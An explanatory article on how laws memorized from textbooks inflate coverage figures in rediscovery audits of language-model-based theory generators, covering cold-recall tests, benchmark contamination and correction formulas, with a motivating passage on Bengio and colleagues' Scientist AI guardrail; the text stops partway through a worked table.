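# Memorized scientific laws in rediscovery audits of AI theory generators

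## What a rediscovery audit of a theory generator measures

A theory generator is a trained AI system that takes data or a question and proposes hypotheses or laws to explain it. A rediscovery audit tests such a system on laws that scientists already know. The auditor supplies data that a law governs, such as planetary orbits for one of Kepler's laws, and checks whether the generator proposes that law. The auditor then uses the share of tested laws that the generator proposed to estimate how many worthwhile hypotheses it would reach in general, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

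Since the late 1970s, researchers have judged discovery programs by whether they can rediscover known laws. The results have become harder to interpret now that people build generators on large language models, which are networks trained to predict how a text continues, because the training text includes textbooks that contain those laws.

### What a missing hypothesis can cost

One motive for building a theory generator is safety. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a design called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model takes in observations and produces "explanatory theories" that would account for them, and its inference machine uses those theories to work out how probable an answer to a question is. Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system in research, but they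 also propose it as a guardrail. Before another AI system acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action does harm, and the action would be blocked if the estimate were too high.

That estimate is an average over theories. Each theory $h$ gets a weight that depends on how briefly one can state it and how well it accounts for the observed data $D$. In symbols, with $L(h)$ for the length of the theory in bits:

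$$P(h\mid D)\;\propto\;2^{-L(h)}\,P(D\mid h), \qquad P(\text{harm}\mid D)=\sum_h P(\text{harm}\mid h)\,P(h\mid D)$$

A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, and must fit the data better to make up the difference.

Bengio and colleagues raise the case of two equally good explanations, only one of which predicts that an action is harmful. In an invented example, the chance of harm is 80 per cent under the first explanation and 2 per cent under the second. The average is 41 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the action. If the generator never proposes the first explanation, the second takes all the weight, the estimate drops to 2 per cent, and the action may well go ahead. A reviewer who inspected the second explanation would find nothing wrong with it, because it is short, fits the data and is as good as it was before. Checking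 the proposals, however carefully, will not reveal the missing explanation.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their training objective pushes the generator to cover every plausible hypothesis, but a system with finite computing power can still miss some. They compare the search to a visually impaired person with an altimeter trying to find all the mountains in the world, who can never be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot on the map. As a partial remedy, they propose giving the system all existing human theories as candidates. This covers theories already in print, but they say it does not guarantee the discovery of better ones.

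The short-term version of their plan relies even more on the library, because it further trains an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses. Such a generator starts with much of published science stored in its weights.

### Coverage, and the list that nobody has

Coverage is the share of the hypotheses a generator ought to propose that it does propose within a stated number of attempts. Let $H$ be a set of target hypotheses, let $D_h$ be the data that the auditor supplies for target $h$, and let $P_k(D_h)$ be the set of proposals that the generator makes from those data in $k$ attempts. Then

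$$C_k(H)=\frac{\left|\{\,h\in H : h\in P_k(D_h)\,\}\right|}{|H|}$$

If the auditor tests 40 laws, allows ten attempts at each, and finds the right law among the proposals for 30 of them, coverage is 0.75.

Coverage depends heavily on the number of attempts, $k$. A generator that proposes a law in 5 per cent of independent attempts has a 40 per cent chance of proposing it at least once in ten attempts, and a chance above 99 per cent in a hundred. A coverage figure reported without $k$ is close to meaningless, because a program that printed every possible formula would eventually score 1.

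The auditor of a Scientist AI would like $H$ to contain the important true hypotheses that nobody has written down. Nobody can list these, and without a list the auditor can neither recognise a hit nor calculate what fraction of $H$ the generator found. Using known laws makes both possible, but it assumes that the generator finds known laws about as often as it would find unknown ones given equally good data. Known laws are an unusual sample in at least two ways. People managed to find them, so they may be easier to find than average, and they have been written down many thousands of times.

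### Equations as test targets

Laws in the form of equations suit a rediscovery audit because an auditor can compare one equation with another. Finding such equations from data is called symbolic regression. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) defines the task as finding the correct symbolic expression for an unknown function $f$, given a table of numbers whose rows have the form $\{x_1,\dots,x_n,y\}$, where $y=f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. The task is hard because formulas are strings of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Trying them all in order could take longer than the age of the universe.

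An equation can be split into its form and its constants. In Newton's law of gravitation, $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$, the form is the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance, and $G$ is a constant that can be fitted to measurements afterwards. *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that makes this split explicit. A language model writes an equation "skeleton" with placeholders for the constants, a standard optimisation routine fits the constants to the data, and the fitted equation scores higher the smaller its errors are. The best skeletons then go back into the prompt as examples for the next round.

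The same split gives two ways to score an answer. Structural recovery means proposing the right form, whatever the fitted constants are. Predictive fit means predicting data that the auditor held back. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scores both, because two equations can look alike but give different numbers, or look different but give nearly the same ones.

Using rediscovery as a test goes back to BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their collaborators wrote from the late 1970s on. In *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, Langley (1979) offered the program's rediscovery of versions of the ideal gas law, Kepler's third law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and two of Galileo's laws as proof of its generality. The aim was psychological. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) wanted to test whether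 creative thinking is ordinary problem solving on a larger scale. A program that reached a famous law from the discoverer's data by a few simple rules would show that such rules were enough for that discovery, which is a much more modest claim than one about what share of all discoveries a system would make.

Even so, knowledge of the answers leaked into these tests. Bradshaw and colleagues say they debugged the early versions of BACON mainly on data for Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and Snell's law of refraction, so success on those three is weak evidence of general ability. Their main example in 1983, Joseph Black's law for the temperature of mixtures, was a fairer test because they had not built the program with it in mind. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that BACON.1 found Kepler's law from data on three imaginary planets, which its programmers had made up to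 fit the law exactly, and that BACON.4 was given the sines of the angles when its task was to find the sine law. *Prediction and Inference* (2024) adds that BACON started from a table of distances and periods, whereas Kepler started from the positions of planets as seen from Earth and had to guess that distance and period were the quantities to compare.

Modern work mostly uses a larger set of targets. Udrescu and Tegmark took 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a university textbook, and generated a table of numbers for each. Their program recovered all 100 equations, while the best publicly available software before it recovered 71. Some later papers refer to 120 equations. The other 20 come from four textbooks that are more advanced, according to *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023).

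The AI Feynman program used the numerical values and physical units of the variables. It searched for features common in physics, such as symmetry, and trained a fresh neural network on each table. It was not trained on the *Feynman Lectures*, so its perfect score is evidence that it could derive formulas from tables. The same score from a language model would be much harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues note in *LLM-SRBench* that the original set lacked verbal descriptions of the problems, which methods that rely on a language model's scientific knowledge need. The auditor therefore adds the names and meanings of the variables, which give the model a strong hint about the formula.

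### Kepler's third law by two routes

Kepler's third law is simple enough to work through by hand and is still used as a test. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses it to test a program that looks for quantities that stay constant across a data set. The data are the orbits of 13 planets and dwarf planets.

Let $T$ be the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and let $a$ be its average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance. The law says that $T^2=a^3$, or equivalently

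$$T=a^{1.5}$$

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, and $5.2^{1.5}$ is 11.9, so a year on Jupiter lasts 11.9 of ours. Saturn is 9.54 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so by the same calculation its year lasts 29.5 of ours.

A generator that has never been exposed to the law and has only the first two columns of numbers below could use BACON's rule of thumb. When two quantities vary together, the rule is to compute their ratio or product and treat the result as a new quantity if it is not constant.

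| Planet | $a$ | $T$ | $a/T$ | $a^2/T$ | $a^3/T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.438 | 2.280 | 1.000 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.324 | 3.089 | 1.000 |

Distance and period rise together, so try the ratio $a/T$. It falls as $a$ rises, so multiply the two, which gives $a^2/T$. This rises while $a/T$ falls, so multiply those, which gives $a^3/T^2$, and the last column is constant to within the rounding of the data. A generator that already suspected a power law, $T=a^p$, could get there faster. Jupiter and Saturn alone give $p=\ln(29.46/11.86)/\ln(9.54/5.20)$, which is 1.50. (The exponent here has to count as part of the form. If the auditor treated it as one more constant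 to fit, any power law at all would pass for Kepler's.)

The second route is much shorter. The task description asks for a formula that gives a planet's orbital period from its distance to the Sun. Physics textbooks repeatedly use the words "orbital period" alongside Kepler's third law, so any generator trained on them can write $T=a^{1.5}$ from the description alone. It would write the same formula if the auditor deleted every row of the table.

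Both routes end in the same formula, so each adds one hit to coverage and gets a perfect score for structural recovery. Predictive fit doesn't separate them either. If Saturn is held back as a test, both generators predict a period of 29.5 years. More planets or more precise measurements wouldn't help, because any score that depends only on the answer must be the same for identical answers. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about scientific agents in general, that a formula from memory may be indistinguishable from one inferred from the evidence. Reading the generator's working is not a reliable way to tell them apart, since a system can recall the law first and compute the ratios afterwards.

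In *LLM-SR*, Shojaee and colleagues found that their method reached low errors on the Feynman problems in fewer than 20 rounds, which they took as a sign of recitation. Speed alone proves little, because a capable search would also find an easy formula quickly. But they also found that a language model assigned higher probability to the Feynman equations than to new problems they had devised, which likewise suggests recitation.

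People can find a law from data alone. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) describes an experiment in which 14 people received Kepler's distances and periods as unlabeled numbers. Four of them found the 3/2-power law, and a fifth came very close. Removing the labels took away the verbal cue, which was probably enough to keep these volunteers from recalling the law. It is a weaker precaution with a language model, which may have seen 0.387, 0.723 and 1.524 together in many tables of the planets.

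Recall is not a fault in a theory generator. Bengio and colleagues want their system to have every published theory available, and a guardrail that recalls the relevant law is as useful as one that derives it. Recall becomes a problem when an auditor uses hits on known laws to estimate coverage of unknown ones. The generator can produce a law that nobody has written down only by deriving it, so the auditor has to know how many of the hits were recalled. That requires changing the test, for example by withholding the data to see what the generator can still state, or by altering the law so that the remembered formula is wrong.

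## Testing which laws the generator can state without data

The simplest way to test whether a generator needs the data is to withhold it. The auditor gives the generator only the names and descriptions of the variables, asks for the law and checks the answer. Stating the law correctly this way is called cold recall. If the auditor runs this check on every test law before the main audit, they will know which correct answers in that audit the generator could have given without data.

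In 2024 and 2025, researchers noticed that language models solved textbook problems suspiciously easily. In 2026, Huang and colleagues published a full protocol for measuring cold recall.

### Early signs of recitation

One early sign was how strongly a model expected textbook equations. In *LLM-SR*, Shojaee and colleagues gave the open-source language model Mixtral-8x7B a description of each problem and calculated the perplexity of the correct equation. A language model writes one token (a word, symbol or fragment of one) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. For an equation of $N$ tokens,

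$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of the $i$th token given everything before it. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model was certain of every token. Take an invented equation of 20 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1 and the chance of writing the whole equation in one attempt is 12 per cent. If it gives each token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4 and the chance is about one in a trillion.

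The Feynman equations had a much lower median perplexity than the equations from three new problems, two about oscillators and one about the growth of *E. coli* bacteria. Memorization would produce this gap, but the comparison is loose because the new equations are strange. In one of them, the acceleration of an oscillator at position $x$ includes the term $x\cos x$, which no physicist would guess from a description of the problem. Mixtral would probably have assigned this equation a high perplexity even if it had never memorized a formula. A fairer test would compare each textbook equation with a false one that is equally short and plausible.

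The other sign was how quickly errors fell on the Feynman problems, and here the details point towards recitation. In LLM-SR, the data influence the language model only indirectly, through the choice of equations for later prompts. The first prompt contains a problem description, variable names and a linear equation as a template, but no measurements. The data may therefore have helped reduce an error that falls over fifteen rounds, but if the model produces the correct form in the first round, the data have determined only the fitted constants.

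With GPT-3.5 as the language model, the error on Feynman problems often became low in a single pass. One problem asks for the brightness produced when two light sources interfere. The prompt named the two intensities, $I_1$ and $I_2$, and the phase difference $\delta$, and the model answered straight away with

$$I=c_1\sqrt{I_1I_2}\cos\delta+c_2I_1+c_3I_2+c_4$$

This is the textbook formula once the fitting routine has set $c_1=2$, $c_2=c_3=1$ and $c_4=0$.

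A year later, in *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and many more problems. They used 100 Feynman equations and two sets of new problems. One set has 111 textbook equations solved for an unusual variable, such as the mass of an oscillator instead of its energy, and the other has 128 equations that combine familiar terms with invented ones. On the Feynman equations, numerical error dropped sharply within the first few iterations, and the model got the equation's form wrong much less often than on the new problems.

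Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether the Feynman equations were easier only because they were shorter. They counted the operators, variables and constants in each equation and compared the originals with rearranged equations of the same size, averaging over all methods and models. The originals were still much easier, even among equations with 15 parts or fewer, so length does not explain the gap.

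Selection may explain some of it. Shojaee and colleagues say they removed any rearranged equation that Llama-3.1-8B could solve without data, but they did not filter the originals this way. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because their reported counts include no equations removed for that reason. They started with 471 candidates and removed 53 that had no analytic solution and 307 that were too complex, which leaves the final 111.

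### A baseline without data

*LLM-SRBench* also includes a direct version of the test, a data-blind baseline in which the model proposes an equation from the problem description alone. The table compares the baseline's structural recovery on the rearranged equations with that of LLM-SR, which uses the data.

| Model | Without data | LLM-SR, with data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 30.6% |
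| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 31.5% |

On the equations with invented terms, the baseline scored zero for every model in every field, except that GPT-4o-mini got 4.5 per cent of the physics problems right.

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge is not enough to solve these problems, which seems right for this benchmark. But the benchmark's designers chose problems that resist recitation, so the low baseline is weak evidence of how much these models can recite in general. Llama still solved about four of the 111 equations without data, although the filter was supposed to have removed every equation that Llama could solve that way. A model that fails to state a law on one attempt may state it on the next, so a recall test needs several attempts at each law and a rule for combining them.

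### The cold-recall protocol

Huang and colleagues built a recall test into SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark of 118 problems from current research in six fields. Most problems come with more than one published formula. The recall test uses the one that performs best on the benchmark's data, because the models have to beat that formula in the main test.

The prompt lists the quantity to predict and the input variables, with their names, symbols, units, descriptions and typical ranges. It leaves out the data, the citation and the text of the source paper. The model has to give the usual formula for the quantity from memory, as a short Python function. If there are several standard forms, it should give the most commonly cited one.

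Each model answers every problem five times, with sampling settings that allow the answers to vary. A second language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether each answer has the same form as the target. An answer matches if it has the same exponents, number of terms, variables and type of function, even if its fitted coefficients differ or its terms are algebraically rearranged. For example, $T=2a^{1.5}$ would match Kepler's third law, but $T=a^2$ would not. A model counts as having recalled the law if at least three of its five answers match.

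Everything depends on the judge, so Huang and colleagues checked it against people. Five researchers with scientific training labelled 135 answers, 15 from each of nine models, without knowing which model had written an answer or what the judge had decided. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of the experts on 89 per cent of the answers. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

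$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The judge's kappa was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the answers. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, so the judge was about as reliable as another expert.

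That still leaves disagreement on about 15 of the 135 answers. The three-of-five rule removes some of these errors, because one wrong judgment changes the result only when the count is at the threshold. It doesn't help when a model writes the same borderline formula five times and the judge makes the same mistake each time.

### What fourteen models could recall

Huang and colleagues ran the test on fourteen models from seven companies and sorted the problems into three tiers by how many models recalled the law. All fourteen models recalled it in the 11 Canon problems, only some did in the 61 Mid problems, and none did in the 46 Moat problems. Canon includes the Beer–Lambert law for the absorption of light, the Gutenberg–Richter law for the frequency of earthquakes of different sizes, and the "gravity" equation that economists use for trade between countries.

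Recall ranged from 15.3 per cent of the laws for GPT-4o-mini to 44.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models did not always recall more. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled far more than its predecessor, Opus 4.8 (33.9 per cent), but GPT-6, also at 33.9 per cent, recalled slightly less than GPT-5.5.

The tiers depend on which models are in the panel. GPT-4o-mini recalled only 18 laws, so Canon could contain at most 18, however famous the others were. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled 52, and the panel as a whole recalled 72. An auditor testing a single generator should use that generator's own results, since it may easily recall a law in the Mid tier.

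Recall also varied by field and type of problem. The models recalled 44.5 per cent of laws in ecology and hydrology but only 21.1 per cent in materials science and engineering. They recalled 40.8 per cent on problems where one formula applies to several groups with different constants, and 24.6 per cent on problems with a single set of constants. Huang and colleagues think recall was higher on the grouped problems because these are often organised around a named law.

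On the same test, ten OpenAI models recalled an average of 58.8 per cent of the AI Feynman equations and 28.3 per cent of the SciLaws-Bench laws. GPT-6 recalled 76.0 and 33.9 per cent, respectively. In a rediscovery audit on the AI Feynman set, GPT-6 could therefore produce about three quarters of the laws without using the data.

Huang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that their test is neither too lax nor too strict, since it gives a high score to a set of problems known to be familiar. The gap is good evidence that the test responds to familiarity, but it does not prove that familiarity explains the whole gap, because textbook physics equations are also easier to derive from first principles than the empirical formulas in SciLaws-Bench.

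The tiers are somewhat related to how the models perform when they have data. In one of the benchmark's main tests, a model receives real measurements and tries to beat the best published formula. Averaged over the models, the submitted formula did about as well as the published one on 49 per cent of Canon problems and 16 per cent of Moat problems. It beat the published formula on 12 per cent of Canon problems and 36 per cent of Moat problems. For example, on the Canon problem about gravity at different latitudes, GPT-5.5 recalled the published formula and tied with it. On a Moat problem about the efficiency of chillers, it fitted a new form that did considerably better than the published one.

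This pattern would appear if models submitted the remembered formula whenever they had one. But the formulas may be famous because they fit well, and then even a model that had never seen them would find them hard to improve on.

### What a data-free hit proves

If the generator states a law without being given the data, that proves it did not need the data, but not that it memorized the law, because it could have produced it in other ways.

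Dimensional analysis is the most obvious one. The two sides of a physical equation must have the same units, and sometimes only one formula satisfies that requirement. Suppose the prompt asks for a planet's orbital period $T$ in seconds and lists two inputs. One is the distance $a$ in metres and the other is $GM$, the gravitational constant times the mass of the Sun, in cubic metres per second squared. Try a product of powers with a constant $C$ that has no units:

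$$T=C\,a^{p}\,(GM)^{q}$$

The metres must cancel, so $p+3q=0$. The right-hand side must be in seconds, so $-2q=1$. The only solution is $q=-\tfrac12$ and $p=\tfrac32$, which gives

$$T=C\,\frac{a^{3/2}}{\sqrt{GM}}$$

This is Kepler's third law. The true value of $C$ is $2\pi$, but the judge ignores constants, so a generator that had never been exposed to the law would get full marks. The prompt in the SciLaws-Bench test includes the units of every variable, so a generator can use the same method there wherever the units are informative.

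Dimensional analysis often cannot determine a law's form. If the prompt gives only a planet's distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's, and asks for its period in years, a fitted coefficient can carry whatever units are needed, so any exponent is allowed. The same is true of many empirical laws, such as the one in Canon that relates an animal's metabolic rate to a power of its body mass. Snell's law of refraction relates two angles and a refractive index, none of which has units, so dimensional analysis cannot constrain its form. GPT-3.5 still wrote the correct form in one pass when Shojaee and colleagues gave it the problem. Dimensional analysis can therefore explain some, but not all, of the laws that generators state correctly without data, and it probably explains more of them in AI Feynman than in SciLaws-Bench.

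A generator can also derive a specific law from a more general one. The interference formula follows in a few lines from the facts that overlapping waves add and that intensity is proportional to the square of the amplitude. A model that had memorized these facts but not the formula could still derive it. Whether that counts as recall depends partly on the definition, but it differs from repeating a sentence from a textbook.

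The odd result in the data-blind baseline may be a third case. GPT-4o-mini solved 4.5 per cent of the physics problems with invented terms, or about two problems. It is unlikely to have memorized those equations from a published source, because another model, GPT-4o, had helped write them and screened them for novelty. GPT-4o-mini may have guessed them, perhaps because the two models come from the same company and find similar terms plausible. Shojaee and colleagues also used GPT-4o to compare equations, and it may have judged these two wrongly. It agreed with human raters about 95 per cent of the time, so two false hits would not be surprising.

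Distinguishing derivation from recall matters for coverage because a generator that can derive a formula from units or general principles can also derive some laws that nobody has written down. An auditor who discards every data-free hit will therefore discard some that reflect real ability. To help separate the two, the auditor could repeat the test with the units deleted, and then with the units kept but the variables given neutral names. The generator probably used dimensional analysis for hits that disappear without the units, and memory for those that disappear when the names change.

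### What a miss leaves open

A miss is weaker evidence than a hit, because a generator that fails to state the law from one prompt may still have memorized it and may produce it later in the audit.

The threshold alone makes this likely. Let $p$ be the chance that a single answer states the law correctly, and suppose that the answers are independent. The chance that at least three of five match is

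$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

A rediscovery audit usually applies a more generous rule, which counts a hit if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The table compares the two rules for ten attempts.

| Chance per answer, $p$ | At least three of five | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% |

A law that the generator recites in about one of five attempts will nearly always fail a recall test that requires three matches in five, yet the generator will probably recite it at least once in an audit with ten attempts. The three-of-five rule is a reasonable test of whether the generator states a law reliably. To correct a coverage figure, the auditor should instead give the generator as many attempts without data as with it, and count a law as recalled if any attempt matches.

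The choice of target can also hide recall, because the prompt asks for the most commonly cited formula, which may not be the target, the formula that performs best on the data. Huang and colleagues tested this by accepting any published formula that explained at least 90 per cent of the variance in the data. Only 16 of the 118 problems had two or more such formulas, and the average recall rate rose by about half a percentage point. This is a small problem for SciLaws-Bench, at least where the rival formulas fit well. Recalling a popular but inferior formula still counts as a miss, though the generator may need only a small correction from the data to reach the target.

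Partial memory is harder to rule out. A model that remembers four terms of a five-term formula fails the test, because the number of terms is part of the form. With the data, it may detect that something is missing, try a few additions and arrive at the published law. The audit would then record the law as found from the data, even though most of the formula came from memory.

Finally, the data themselves may trigger recall, as the distances of the planets could. A curve that levels off at high values may also prompt a model to recall a formula that the variable names did not. The recall test can't detect this because it withholds the data. There is some indirect evidence that a formula missed on the recall test can still appear later. When Huang and colleagues let the models query simulators that ran on altered versions of the laws, the published part of the formula appeared in 61 per cent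 of the runs on Moat problems. The models may have derived it from the simulators' output or remembered it after seeing that output, and the recall test can't distinguish between the two.

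## How recalled laws inflate a coverage figure

An ordinary coverage figure combines laws the generator can recall with laws it cannot. Once the auditor has used a recall test to measure the size of each group, they can work out how much the recalled laws raise the figure.

### The inflation formula

Let $m$ be the share of test laws that the generator can recall, $r$ its coverage of those laws, and $c$ its coverage of the rest. Observed coverage is the average of $r$ and $c$, weighted by the size of the groups:

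$$C_{\text{obs}} = m\,r+(1-m)\,c$$

The auditor is interested in $c$, because no generator can recall a law that nobody has written down. Subtracting $c$ from both sides gives the excess:

$$C_{\text{obs}}-c = m\,(r-c)$$

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, calculate the same quantity for ordinary benchmarks by taking a model's score on a whole benchmark and subtracting its score on the questions that do not overlap with its training text. They note that this kind of comparison shows only a correlation, since nobody has retrained the model without the overlapping questions.

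Suppose that a generator always proposes a law it can recall ($r=1$) and finds 15 per cent of the others ($c=0.15$). Both numbers are invented, but the values of $m$ are the average recall rates that Huang and colleagues measured for ten OpenAI models.

| Test set | $m$ | Observed coverage | Excess over $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman | 0.588 | 65% | 50 points |
| SciLaws-Bench | 0.283 | 39% | 24 points |

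The generator is the same in both rows. Only the test set has changed, and the reported coverage differs by 26 points.

### How the excess depends on recall

With these values of $r$ and $c$, each ten-point increase in $m$ raises the reported figure by 8.5 points. GPT-6 could recall 76 per cent of the AI Feynman laws, and using that share for $m$ would give a reported figure of 80 per cent.

Lowering $r$ shrinks the excess. A generator might fail to propose a law it can recall, for instance because noise in the data leads it to a different formula. If it proposed only 80 per cent of the laws it can recall, the AI Feynman figure would drop from 65 to 53 per cent. If $r$ equalled $c$, there would be no excess, however large $m$ was. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models, gives a similar result for the Natural Questions benchmark. An estimated 52 per cent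 of the benchmark overlapped with the training text, with virtually no effect on the score. But overlap there meant shared strings of eight tokens, which don't necessarily let a model reproduce the answer. A law counts as recalled here only if the generator has already stated it without data, so $r$ will usually be close to 1.

When $r$ is 1, the recalled laws carry no information about $c$, because a generator would get them all right whether it could find every law from data or none. A second generator, with $c=0.30$, is twice as good at finding unrecalled laws as the one above. At $m=0.588$, the first scores 65 per cent and the second 71. At $m=0.9$ they score 91.5 and 93 per cent, and at $m=1$ both score 100.

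Adding famous laws to the test set therefore doesn't make the audit more informative. If a generator can recall 76 of 100 laws, only 24 are left to estimate $c$. If it finds four of those, the estimate is 17 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 36 per cent.

It is tempting to assume that $r=1$ and solve the formula for $c$:

$$c=\frac{C_{\text{obs}}-m\,r}{1-m}$$

This is risky when $m$ is large, because dividing by $1-m$ magnifies any error. With observed coverage of 65 per cent and $m=0.588$, the answer is 15 per cent if $r$ is 1 but 29 per cent if $r$ is 0.9. Counting the hits among the unrecalled laws directly is safer.

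The excess hardly matters for some purposes, such as choosing between models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public language models on the original questions of four benchmarks and on reworded versions. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997), which they attribute to the models having memorized the benchmarks to a similar degree. But an auditor who reports 65 per cent coverage is making a claim about one generator, and that claim is wrong even if every rival's figure is equally inflated.

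Theory generators may differ in how many laws they recall. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest recall on SciLaws-Bench and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest. If both had $r=1$ and $c=0.15$, their coverage figures would be 28 and 52 per cent, respectively.

### Other routes to overstatement

The choice of test laws sets $m$. Textbooks are a convenient source of laws that everyone agrees are true, but recall is also highest for those laws. Rearranging the equations helps, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A-SR*, a paper on a symbolic regression system built on language models, that a rearranged equation can keep recognisable pieces of the original. The auditor still has to measure $m$ for a rearranged test set, because it can be substantial.

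Exact matches with textbook equations are not enough to measure recall, because a successful search would also produce them. *LLM-ACES* (2026), which presents a system for finding the equations of processes that change over time, reports exact recovery of 31 out of 120 Feynman equations and treats this as a sign of recall.

The error becomes serious when the auditor applies the observed rate to unknown laws. For those laws $m$ is zero, so the formula reduces to $c$, and even $c$ is too high if the unknown laws are harder to find than the unrecalled ones in the test. An auditor who applied the 65 per cent to unknown laws would expect the generator to miss about one in three, but on the invented numbers it would miss 17 in 20.

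Developers can also raise $m$ unintentionally if they try several ways of describing the variables and keep the one that scores best on known laws. Zhao and colleagues note that variable names, units and problem descriptions can all act as cues, so the best-scoring description may just be the one that triggers the most recall. If it raised $m$ from 0.3 to 0.6, observed coverage would rise from 40.5 to 66 per cent, with $c$ still at 15 per cent. There seems to be no published study of how often this happens. Developers can guard against it with little effort by choosing the wording on a separate set of laws, then running the recall test with exactly the wording used in the audit. Huang and colleagues gave the models only part of the task description in their recall test, so the full description could have prompted recall of laws that the test missed.

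*LLM-ACES* instead removes the cues. In two of its equation sets, neutral labels such as $x_0$ and $x_1$ replace the names of the systems and variables, but the numbers are unchanged. This should lower $m$, although it also removes information that a scientist would legitimately use.

Finally, recall can make a small number of attempts look sufficient. A recalled law tends to appear immediately. Shojaee and colleagues often saw this with the Feynman formulas in the first pass of *LLM-SR*, when the model writes four candidate equations. A law the generator must find from data may take far longer. Suppose, with $m=0.588$ as before, that the generator states every recalled law on its first attempt and has a 2 per cent chance of finding an unrecalled one on each attempt.

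| Attempts | Coverage of unrecalled laws | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 66% |
| 100 | 87% | 95% |

On new problems, the generator would miss 82 per cent of the laws it had to find from data if it were given ten attempts, though it could find most of them with more. An auditor might still reasonably decide that ten are enough, because observed coverage rises by only six points between one attempt and ten. Plotting the unrecalled laws separately would have shown that their coverage was still rising.

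More attempts don't always help this much. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee and colleagues allowed 1,000 language model calls per problem. The best method still found the right form of only 28 per cent of the equations with invented terms in the field where it did best.

### Reporting coverage by recall tier

The simplest correction is to report results for recalled laws and other laws separately, with counts. For the invented generator on a set of 100 laws, the report would give 59 of 59 recalled laws and 6 of the other 41. Readers could still calculate the 65 per cent, but they could also see that most of it came from recalled laws.

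Well-known laws also tend to be simple, which complicates comparisons between tiers. Kepler's third law needs one variable and one exponent, whereas an empirical formula for chiller efficiency may need many terms. A generator that had memorized none of these laws would probably still do better on the famous ones, so the gap between tiers is partly due to difficulty. The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, and *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests that this is partly because they are shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online.

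*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects a correction. The study used pairs of language models trained in the same way, except that one model in each pair was also trained on benchmark questions, some repeated up to 256 times. The other model's score shows what the first would have scored without memorization. The study used these results to simulate 500-question tests with 30 per cent of the questions memorized.

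When memorization was unrelated to difficulty, dropping the memorized questions recovered the clean score. When the model had memorized mainly hard questions, dropping them left an easier test, so the corrected score was too high. When it had memorized mainly easy questions, the uncorrected score was surprisingly accurate, because the model would have answered many of them correctly anyway.

Famous laws are probably somewhat easier to find from data than the others. Dropping them leaves a harder test, so $c$ will understate what the generator would have scored on the whole set without recalling any laws. Making no correction would still give a much larger error here, unless the generator could find nearly all the famous laws from data.

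### Matching laws on complexity

The auditor can separate the effect of familiarity from that of simplicity by comparing recalled and unrecalled laws of similar complexity. One measure of complexity, used in *LLM-SRBench*, is the number of parts in the equation. The right-hand side of $T=a^{1.5}$ has three parts: the power operation, $a$ and 1.5. The right-hand side of Newton's $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$ has nine.

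The auditor sorts the laws into bands by this count and calculates coverage of the unrecalled laws in each band. The auditor then uses that rate to estimate how the generator would have done on the band's recalled laws if it had not recalled them. Here is an invented audit of 100 laws.

| Complexity | Recalled laws found | Unrecalled laws found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 parts or fewer | 45 of 45 | 4 of 10 |
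| More than 10 parts | 15 of 15 | 3 of 30 |
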